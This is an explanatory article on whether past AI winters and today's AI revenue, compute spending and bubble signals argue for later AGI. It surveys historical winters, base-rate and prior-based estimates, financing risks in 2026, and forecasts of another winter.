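# "AI winter" in arguments about AGI timelines

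## What is an AI winter, and do past winters argue for late AGI?

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it both fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two, and *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) gives the customary dates of 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Each followed a boom in which researchers, companies and governments expected far more than the technology delivered.

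The term dates from 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel in Austin, Texas, on whether expectations for AI had run too high. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the large American and Japanese government programmes would collapse, every startup would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", but thought it unlikely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. Schank said big companies were filling their AI groups with people who barely knew the subject, and expected the companies' disappointed presidents to complain to the leaders of the Defense Department. Schank also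 called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although later retellings have Schank describing a chain reaction in which gloom spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

Several setbacks brought on the first winter. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that machine translation had failed, and the government cancelled its funding. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks (webs of adjustable units loosely modelled on neurons) could not solve certain elementary problems. In 1973 James Lighthill gave the British government a damning report, and it then ended support for AI at all but two universities, according to the histories that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) surveyed for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cut its own spending on AI around the same time.

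The AI boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) explains that these programs failed on unfamiliar cases because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules. The programs were also expensive to maintain. In 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed, because general-purpose workstations did the same work for less. DARPA cut its AI funding again soon afterwards.

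### The argument from past winters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Some people expect it within a few years. Sceptics point out that earlier AI booms also came with confident forecasts of human-level AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960, in a passage usually quoted from a 1965 book, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Each boom ended in disappointment. Sceptics argue that the present boom resembles the earlier ones, so we should assign a lower probability to AGI arriving early.

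In a long Twitter thread in 2023, William Eden dismissed worries about dangerous AI because another winter was coming. Eden's reasons were mostly technical. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, looked exhausted. Eden also argued that a system that is right 99% of the time is little use in the parts of the economy that create most of the value, and that keeping a car between cones in an open desert is much easier than driving it through a busy city. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that the boom then under way did not differ much from earlier ones, a claim that does not depend on hardware trends.

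Mitchell attributes the repeated overconfidence to four habits of thought. People treat success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. They assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines, although walking down a crowded pavement has proved harder to automate than chess. They name programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then assume that the machines have those abilities. Finally, they assume that intelligence doesn't need a body. None of these habits depends on a particular technology, and in 2021 Mitchell expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue.

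In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions, with dates attached, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has graded them publicly every New Year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. He argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people who see one moving fast wrongly assume the others will keep up.

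### A cause of delay, or evidence of overconfidence?

These arguments use past winters in two ways that people often confuse. A winter could delay AGI because money and researchers would leave the field. Eden mostly makes this argument in the thread. Past winters could also be evidence that people inside a boom overrate it, in which case the early date for AGI was never well founded, whether or not another winter comes. Mitchell makes this second kind of argument.

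How much delay should one expect? A natural starting point is the base rate, meaning how often the thing has happened before. Two winters have begun in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which launched the field. That is a rate of 2/70, or about 2.9% a year. If winters strike at random at that rate, the chance of at least one beginning within *t* years is

1 − e^(−2t/70),

which comes to 13% for five years and 25% for ten.

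Suppose also that a winter lasts six years, as both past winters did by the usual dates, and that progress towards AGI stops completely during it. A 25% chance of losing six years adds 1.5 years to the expected date, so someone who expected AGI in 2035 would now expect it in mid-2036. Some historians extend the second winter to 2000, and a 13-year winter would add a little over three years. Even these figures overstate the delay, since some research continues through any winter.

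A different calculation produces a much more alarming number. Both completed booms ended in winter, so what is the chance that this one will? Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally:

(2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 3/4.

This 3/4 has no date attached, so it would include a winter that began in 2060, long after AGI. Even if a six-year winter were certain to arrive before AGI, it would delay AGI by only six years, which isn't enough to move an estimate from 2035 to 2070. An argument for long timelines (a timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive) must instead use past winters to show that the experts' dates were wrong to begin with.

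### How solid is the record?

With only two cases, the estimated 25% chance over ten years is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, and putting those limits into the formula gives a chance between 3% and 64%.

Historians disagree about whether there were two AI winters. Muehlhauser reports that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further and denies that the 1970s winter happened. He counted members of SIGART, the main association for AI researchers at the time, and found 1,241 in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. If a winter requires a fall in interest as well as in funding, the 1970s may not qualify. With only one onset in 70 years, the chance of a new winter drops to 7% within five years and 13%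 within ten. Counting both winters but leaving out the twelve winter years, since a winter cannot begin during a winter, raises those figures to 16% and 29%.

So far, the reference class (the set of cases from which the base rate comes) has been past AI booms. Sceptics who want more cases often turn to the hype cycle, a curve popularised by the consultancy Gartner, in which inflated expectations lead to a trough of disillusionment and then a slow recovery. In *Implications for AI Research*, an AAAI conference paper, Senator (2026) places generative AI just short of the curve's peak.

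The curve is a weak forecasting tool. It gives no dates, and a peak is only recognisable once it has passed. People also tend to draw their examples from technologies remembered for their hype, which leaves out the ones that never had a trough. One of these is the Falcon 9 rocket, which Brooks's own scorecard lists as having 46 launches in its first eight years, followed by growth of 38% a year for the next eight. Expert systems also fit the curve badly, because they had a trough but never recovered as a product. Senator describes how rule-based processing survived as a feature of ordinary database software.

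Senator's own scheme is looser than Gartner's and more useful here. In it, a boom can end in disillusionment, which for AI means a winter, or decline gradually until people understand what the technology is good for. The expectations can also turn out to be justified, as they eventually were for the internet, despite "growing pains". Senator hopes for the gradual decline but does not rule out that scaling up current methods will lead to AGI.

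### Were the experts overconfident?

The argument from past winters depends on the track record of earlier predictions, which Muehlhauser checked against the original sources. Some of the famous predictions are more modest in context. Simon, for example, went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed an even bolder forecast to Minsky, that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was careless elsewhere, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

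A 1972 survey is a better guide than the quotations to what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early, but by much less than the quotations suggest.

The 1980s fit the sceptical story even less well. Muehlhauser concludes that the decade's excitement was mainly about narrow, commercially useful expert systems. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Many senior researchers had learned from the first disappointment and were warning their younger colleagues, which was the purpose of the 1984 panel. So leading experts promised human-level AI before only one of the two winters.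 With a single case, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 probability that the pattern will repeat, not much above the 1/2 it gives with no cases at all.

More recently, experts have underestimated progress. Advances in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them, according to a post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. For short-horizon forecasts, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. This mixed record is a poor basis for discounting experts' current forecasts by a fixed amount.

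One can also estimate the chance of AGI from the long failure to build it, without relying on expert opinion. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, another study for Open Philanthropy, treats each year since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts from an absurdly high 50% chance of success in the first year of research. He instead bases the starting chance on comparable cases, such as other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and his central choice is 1/300.

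In the simplest version of the model, a first-year chance of 1/*X* becomes 1/(*X* + *n*) after *n* failed years. Sixty-four failures therefore lower 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 works out at

1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%.

Decades without AGI hardly change the estimate of someone who expected a long search. They lower an optimist's estimate more, for example from a starting chance of 1/50 to 1/114. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. To put the chance much below 5%, someone must have believed before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

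Measuring trials by effort instead of calendar years raises the estimated probability of AGI by 2036. The central estimate becomes 8% if a trial is a given percentage increase in total researcher-years, and 15% if it is a given percentage increase in compute, the computing power used to develop AI models. Both inputs were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contain a disproportionate share of the trials. A winter contains fewer trials than the same number of boom years, so failing to reach AGI during one is weaker evidence that AGI is difficult. Davidson's weighted average is about 8%, and plausible assumptions give anything from 1% to 18%.

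The starting chance of 1/300 is the weakest part of the model. In the comments under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth participants had been very optimistic, so a high starting chance would not have seemed strange at the time. Sempere also suspected double counting. AGI looks "highly ambitious" partly because people have failed to build it, and the model then lowers the probability of AGI again for the same failure. Davidson replied that automating nearly all labour would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, but conceded that knowing about the failure might have made the range too conservative.

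### The argument in 2026

Davidson deliberately built his framework without evidence about how good current AI systems are. That was defensible for a starting estimate in 2021, but an estimate made in 2026 should depend mostly on that evidence.

Several papers warned about AI's limits in the two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Mitchell's 2021 paper listed conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder than expected. *A brief history of AI* (2021), which offers advice on preventing another winter, cited a review of more than 400 studies that applied machine learning to chest scans of COVID-19 patients; the reviewers found none of them fit for clinical use. In October 2022, *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether nearly ten years of hype were about to end in a new winter, and suggested that AI might need a new scientific paradigm to cope with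 changing situations. The lack of a winter in the seven years since Hanson's remark does not refute the base rate, because two onsets in 70 years imply about an 82% chance of getting through such a period without one. But the mistaken warnings do cast doubt on anyone's ability to predict a winter from the faults of current systems.

In a July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could lead this far. Five years earlier she had told the same interviewer about a program that mastered an Atari game and had to relearn it when someone moved the paddle a few pixels. In the 2026 interview they discussed an AI that had solved the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell accepted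 that this was creative, and wondered how many wrong paths the machine had tried first. She still doubts that such systems reason as people do. The remaining argument, which Mitchell makes in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), is that their abilities are profoundly uneven, excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones.

Brooks has changed his views less. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026 or later, he still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. His record on cars and robots is good, but those predictions concern machines in the physical world, and AGI as defined here is about intellectual work. His one large prediction about AI itself was partly right. In 2018 he predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) between 2023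 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. Yet by his own account those models are built on deep networks with many more layers, so they extend deep learning rather than move beyond it.

The remaining premise is that this boom resembles the others. Senator lists real parallels between expert systems and language models: both are ways of capturing human knowledge, both need specialised hardware, and both crowded out other research. At AAAI's 2025 conference, 264 papers had language models in the title, up from two in 2023. But a boom would have these features whether it ended in a winter or in AGI. To bear on the outcome, a resemblance would have to be in what the methods cannot do.

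*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that mathematical limits on the leading methods, as well as broken promises, contributed to both winters. It separates what a system can represent, what it can learn from a limited number of examples, and what anyone can feasibly train it to do. For example, a single-layer perceptron, the simple network that Minsky and Papert analysed, cannot represent "one or the other but not both". A network with several layers can, but nobody in the 1960s knew how to train one, so the barrier became one of training, which was later overcome. The paper treats such limits as necessary for the winters but not sufficient. The obvious candidate for such a limit in today's models is the unevenness Mitchell describes. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that the models generalise far worse than people and that the problem is fundamental.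 If Sutskever is right, that is a reason to expect AGI late, and it would be just as strong if there had never been an AI winter.

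## Do today's revenue and compute spending make another winter unlikely?

A technical disappointment causes a winter only if the people paying for AI stop paying. Critics of the comparison with past winters think that is now unlikely, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The past winters came when a few government patrons withdrew and products failed.
2. AI companies now earn money from customers, and some of the world's richest companies pay for much of the rest.
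3. So a missed research promise no longer cuts off the money.

### The two booms in figures

AI earned money in the 1980s too. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Its best-known product was XCON, an expert system that chose the components for each Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computer order. By 1986 XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, or about $120 million in today's money. Histories of the period usually put the market for Lisp machines, the specialized computers that ran many AI programs, at around half a billion dollars, or about $1.5 billion today.

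The state programmes were of a similar size. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on research towards machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Japan spent more than $400 million on its ten-year Fifth Generation project, Andrew Pollack reported in the *New York Times* in 1992. Together they spent about $4 billion in today's money over a decade.

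Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion and net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. If the whole AI industry took in $5 billion in 1988, a generous reading of "billions", that would be about $15 billion in today's dollars. Nvidia now takes in that much every twelve days.

The companies that develop AI models are smaller but have grown quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic put its own at $14 billion the following month. Spending is far larger than either company's revenue. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $500 billion that year,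 much of it on data centres and chips for AI.

### Customers did not prevent the last winter

These figures support the critics on one point. In the 1970s and 1980s, DARPA could hurt the whole field by cutting funding, but no government research agency has that power over AI companies now.

The difference in size gives less support to the rest of the argument. The expert-system industry collapsed even though DEC was a satisfied customer with real savings. The disappearance of the Lisp-machine market did not depend on any government withdrawing its support. The critics therefore need a reason to think that today's customers will stay.

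The evidence that businesses benefit from using AI is mixed. An MIT study claimed that 95% of organisations saw no measurable return on their AI investments, and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* says the study set off much of the talk of an AI bubble in autumn 2025. The payments company Klarna relied heavily on AI for customer service, then decided it had gone too far and planned to hire people again. But Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, describes professional services firms where sorting a new client's documents took junior staff up to a week and now takes less than a day. Stringham has a commercial interest because he sells help with adopting AI, but he also thinks many companies bought chatbot licences with no plan for using them.

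One comparison with 1987 favours the critics. Cheap workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but they also made expert systems cheaper to run. A price war among AI developers could bankrupt some of them and still increase the use of AI. The expert systems themselves failed because they did not work well enough.

Rich companies are a weaker safeguard against another winter than they look. Unlike startups, they can afford to keep spending through a disappointment, but they don't have to. A few company boards now have the power DARPA had in 1974 to cut the field's funding, and their shareholders may press them to use it.

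### Where the money comes from

Some of the revenue comes from the AI industry itself. Chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which buy the chipmakers' chips and commit billions to renting the cloud companies' computers. Lenders finance new data centres based on those commitments. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in a developer that spent it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would record $10 billion of sales before the public had paid for anything. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, describes a similar real case, in which Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus for OpenAI, its own customer. Minevich accepts that such loops can fund real growth, but worries that they make demand look more independent than it is and that one default would spread quickly.

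Borrowing has also grown. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt issuance worldwide in 2026, more than double the previous year's. According to Reuters, the Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies alone were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Debt matters when revenue disappoints because a company that misses its interest payments can lose its data centres, whereas shareholders absorb a loss and the company carries on. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* therefore argues that bubbles in new technology can bring real benefits when investors finance them with shares, and that policymakers should worry mainly if AI investment comes to depend on bank credit.

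CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them, is the clearest case of strain. In October 2026 the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, a level that usually indicates financial distress, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032. Minevich cites a Reuters figure of nearly 63% for CoreWeave's chance of defaulting within five years. CoreWeave's chief executive told employees that its signed contracts were more than enough to cover its debts.

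The consultancy Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres need a cumulative $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return (cited in Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*). Spread over five years, that is $1.7 trillion a year, about fifty times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026. The comparison is rough because data centres also earn money from other customers. OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years, and at that pace a fiftyfold increase would take about three and a half years. However, growth that fast becomes harder to sustain as a company gets bigger.

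Missing Gartner's target would not by itself make owners shut down their data centres. An owner who cannot earn 12%, or even recover the purchase price, still does better to run the chips than to switch them off, as long as customers pay more than the running costs. But investors would lose money, and the next round of building would be smaller.

### Is it a bubble?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) argues that developers all train similar models on similar data, so none can keep a lead, and they compete on price and cannot make a profit. Training is still getting more expensive, and one family of Claude models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Marcus says that OpenAI and Anthropic have never been demonstrably profitable, apart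 from one quarter in which Anthropic received heavy subsidies. He also points out that over six months Nvidia's shares had lost 29%, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%.

Marcus concedes that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He also expected Nvidia to stop propping up its customers because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned, but the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, which removes that reason. Some of the falls he cites are gains over a longer period. Marcus writes that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion at its initial public offering and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, so even the lower figure is about four times as high.

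The economist Owen Lamont, of the investment firm Acadian, said "not yet" in January 2026 when asked about an AI bubble. By November he put the chance at 70%, partly because well-informed investors were getting out of stocks, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*. Global AI funding fell 57%, from $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103.3 billion in the third, according to Minevich, although a few giant deals can swing a quarter's total.

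Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers showed the same change of mood. Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) reports that 169 people managing $461 billion took part between 6 and 12 November. The percentage of managers holding more technology stock than their benchmark, minus the percentage holding less, fell from 37% to 12% in a month, the biggest drop since June 2006.

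The managers' answers about spending are more relevant to whether a winter is likely. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more, the lowest share since May 2020, and 38% thought a credit crisis was most likely to begin in the largest cloud companies' bonds. Yet only 3% predicted a recession, and more managers still favoured technology shares than avoided them. Most of these investors seem to expect a pause in spending, which would be much milder than a winter.

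The most alarming number comes from an index of bubbles that economists at London Business School and the University of Cambridge built from 170 years of journalism in *The Economist*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that they ran a language model over some 796,000 articles and kept about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance. The model scored each article for signs of speculation, including how intense the speculative stories were. The economists then turned the scores into estimates using three statistical models, each of which weighted the scores differently.

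The team checked the index against 22 known bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) reports that the index was higher in a bubble than in a normal month in 74% of comparisons, against the 50% expected by chance. For the dot-com bubble, it reports 94%.

For September 2026, one of the three models gave a 97% probability of an AI bubble, and the other two gave about 40%. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) adds that the model that gave 97% had given 92% at the dot-com peak in 2000. Even 40% is well above the historical average. But the gap between 40% and 97% comes from the choice of statistical model, and 22 bubbles are too few to show which model is right. The archive ends in 2013, so the 2026 estimates depend on extending the index by 13 years.

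A high probability of a bubble is also different from a high probability of a crash soon. *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), London Business School's own announcement, told business leaders to prepare for a crash. But none of the study's figures measures the chance of an imminent crash, as The Intellectualist (2026) points out in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*. The researchers found that press coverage implied, on average, a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, but crashes followed only 5.7% of the time. Unusually loud warnings were more informative. According to CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next twelve months by 11%, a useful but modest gain.

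Many investors have heard such warnings before. Ma lists the occasions since 2022 when people announced the end of the boom, including each time Nvidia's market value passed another trillion dollars, from $2 trillion to $5 trillion, and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in early 2025. Share prices later reached new highs. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus, asked "How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine". But he did not think AI companies could keep financing themselves indefinitely while interest rates rose, and the US Federal Reserve was raising them again.

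### What the dot-com crash does and does not suggest

The usual reply to pessimists who predict a crash in AI shares is that the internet survived its own crash. The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to its low in October 2002, but people kept going online during those years. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the number of internet users grew from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005.

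Econofact, an economics website, describes a "profitability bust", in which a technology brings real economic gains but investors cannot capture enough of them as profit. Many dot-com companies went bankrupt this way. Google and Facebook later profited from the technology through targeted advertising, and Microsoft through software fees. Marcus's complaint about price competition fits this pattern. If he is right, shareholders will do badly, but AI's users will get much of the benefit and have little reason to lose interest.

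By the definition used here, a repeat of the dot-com crash might not count as an AI winter, because funding would fall sharply but interest might not. AI systems were also still improving, whereas expert systems had stopped improving by the late 1980s. The research organisation METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

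The comparison is less reassuring about progress towards AGI, because frontier research could slow down while a billion people went on using chatbots. Telecoms companies had laid large amounts of fibre-optic cable before the crash, and internet use could grow for years on cable whose original investors had lost their money. Existing AI models could likewise run on chips already installed, but building a much more capable model by present methods usually takes more chips than the last one did. The chips also age quickly. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as chips. Buildings and power connections would outlast a crash, but after a few years without investment the chips would be out of date.

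### Slower growth without a winter

Progress could also slow without a crash, because spending on compute cannot keep multiplying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI is benefiting from several gains that can happen only once. Companies have gone from spending millions of dollars on a training run to planning clusters that cost hundreds of billions, and they have moved from general-purpose chips to chips designed for AI. He argued that growth must slow once companies have used up these gains, probably by the early 2030s. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly concluded in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that either very powerful AI will arrive by about 2030 or progress will slow considerably.

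The research group Epoch AI examined the physical limits on scaling in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch looked at electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large clusters, and concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, though this doesn't establish whether anyone will pay for it.

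Nvidia's data-centre sales will have to stop doubling every year well before late 2032. Data centres supplied about 93% of the company's latest quarterly revenue, or some $430 billion at an annual rate, and its total revenue had doubled in a year. If data-centre sales kept doubling every year, they would reach almost $7 trillion a year in late 2030 and $28 trillion in late 2032, not far short of the present output of the US economy.

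Growth in computing power can slow sharply even if spending doesn't fall. Suppose that a dollar buys 40% more computing power each year. If spending doubles annually, the computing power that companies buy each year grows 2.8-fold annually, and a tenfold increase takes a little over two years. If spending levels off, even at a very high level, the growth is only 1.4-fold a year, and the same increase takes nearly seven years.

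Davidson counts each fixed percentage increase in compute as one trial, and this method can be used to estimate how this would affect timelines. A year in which spending doubles contains about three times as many trials as a year in which it stays level (log 2.8 / log 1.4 ≈ 3.1). For someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027, the median arrival date with no slowdown is the middle of 2033. If spending levels off at the start of 2031, the annual chance drops to about 3.4% and the median moves to late 2038. By contrast, the base rate of past winters added only a year and a half to the expected date of AGI.

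So the better argument for long timelines may not need a winter, but it depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. Better algorithms could make up for some of the missing compute, particularly if AI systems do more of the research, although researchers also need compute to test algorithms. The financial limit depends on how useful AI becomes, and it would restrict spending most if AI disappointed. Spending $7 trillion a year would be reasonable for AI that could do a large share of the world's paid work, but not for AI that only drafted emails.

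The slowdown could also begin before 2030. The fund managers who predict a spending cut expect it within the next six months, and Minevich expects a wave of distressed and underused data-centre projects between 2028 and 2031. Aschenbrenner and Todd assumed that investors would keep paying for larger clusters until near the end of the decade. By November 2026, that assumption had become one of the less certain parts of their argument.

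## What have forecasters predicted about another winter, and how did they do?

Since 2018 people have estimated the probability of another AI winter or an AI crash, and a few have bet money on it. Scoring such a forecast requires resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether it came true. These are hard to write because share prices, investment, revenue and technical progress don't always decline together. When dot-com shares crashed, the number of people online kept growing. According to Stanford University's AI Index, corporate investment in AI was about a third lower in 2022 than in 2021, but ChatGPT was released in 2022.

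A forecaster can avoid the choice by counting only what people come to call an AI winter. In an online poll in November 2020, people estimated the probability that a period commonly called an AI winter would come before AGI, and one respondent said 70%. But people may not start using the name until years later. Nobody spoke of an "AI winter" until about 1984, four years after the first one is usually said to have ended, and historians still disagree about whether that one happened.

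### The first attempts

An early attempt to define an AI winter measurably appeared on Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points. In June 2018, Anthony (2018), in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*, asked users to predict the value of a custom index at the end of 2021. The 79 forecasters collectively predicted −0.632, and the result was −0.5. These numbers are close, but they are index values, not probabilities of a winter, so they don't show whether the forecasters were right about one coming.

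In late 2019 Robin Hanson, who thought the boom resembled earlier ones, asked a conference audience whether the number of employees at DeepMind, Google's AI company, would fall by 20% within a year. Some people took this as Hanson's prediction, and one, who gave it less than a 15% chance, offered to bet against it. Hanson replied that he had only offered it as a topic for the audience to forecast, and had chosen it because the answer would be known in a year and had some bearing on larger questions.

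Commenters disagreed about whether staff cuts at DeepMind would be a sign of a winter. One said that DeepMind could close an applied department, such as healthcare, and lose a fifth of its staff without any loss of confidence in AI. Another thought that a retreat from applications to basic research was what the start of a winter would look like. DeepMind grew in 2020, so the disagreement didn't matter.

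The investor Peter McCluskey made a broader forecast at the same time. He gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline overall in the next five years or so, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. By the end of 2024, "clearly not" was the best description, although someone looking only at investment in 2022 might have chosen "ambiguous". McCluskey also offered to bet that AI researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019, and was right by a huge margin. He was less successful in arguing that progress would almost certainly slow over the next few years because compute had been growing unsustainably fast.

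### Grunewald's 5%

William Eden predicted an AI winter in a 2023 thread. Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, replied in *The prospect of an AI winter* (2023) and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%. He defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment from a peak to a later low. The base rate of past winters implies a chance of about 18% over the same period.

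Grunewald thought a winter would most likely come only if AI stopped becoming more useful and profitable. He noted that companies developing self-driving cars raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the average for the previous decade, even though the cars had disappointed people for years. He also expected products like ChatGPT to be profitable within a year or two. He was right about demand. OpenAI reportedly expected $1 billion of revenue in 2024 and took in $3.7 billion, but it lost about $5 billion that year. Investors kept putting in money without the profits that Grunewald had expected to keep them interested.

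One problem with Grunewald's threshold is that it almost counts 2015 as an AI winter. According to his own footnotes, corporate investment in AI fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, and a fall one percentage point larger would have met the threshold. Yet nobody calls 2015 an AI winter, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.

Readers made a similar objection about the dot-com crash. One put the chance of a 50% fall in AI investment at over 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, in which investment would hold steady, AI would be widely used and advances would slow. Grunewald agreed that the threshold was permissive. He had chosen it to be generous to Eden, so that a low probability would look more convincing.

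But a more permissive threshold should also come with a higher probability. If falls of about 50% happen at random once a decade, the chance of at least one in seven years is

1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%.

One near miss is weak evidence for that rate, and the AI market was small enough in 2014 that a few deals could change a year's total substantially. Still, 5% seems low for the event Grunewald defined, even if it is reasonable for a real winter.

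The result could also depend on what counts as investment. Minevich reports a drop in AI funding for 2026, a year when the largest cloud companies planned record capital spending. Forecasters predicting annual investment need to specify whether they mean funding or capital spending, especially when the two move in opposite directions.

### Ellen's crash and the bet with Abramovitch

The boldest forecast came from Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser. In a comment of 20 August 2024 on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts, what would you do?*, Ellen gave a probability of 80% or more that within five years AI investment would fall by a large amount and AI companies' shares would crash correspondingly, each for at least three months, which he called an AI winter. He argued that the industry couldn't keep investing more than $600 billion a year for little revenue and no profit at the main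 AI developers.

Over the following months Ellen raised his estimate to 90% and then lowered it to 80%. He later cut it to 40% because he had underestimated how much influence technology leaders would gain over the US government after Donald Trump's election. By the spring of 2025 he had returned to 70%, citing OpenAI's losses, cheap competition from DeepSeek and Microsoft's cancelled data-centre plans, and he thought the drop to 40% had been an overreaction.

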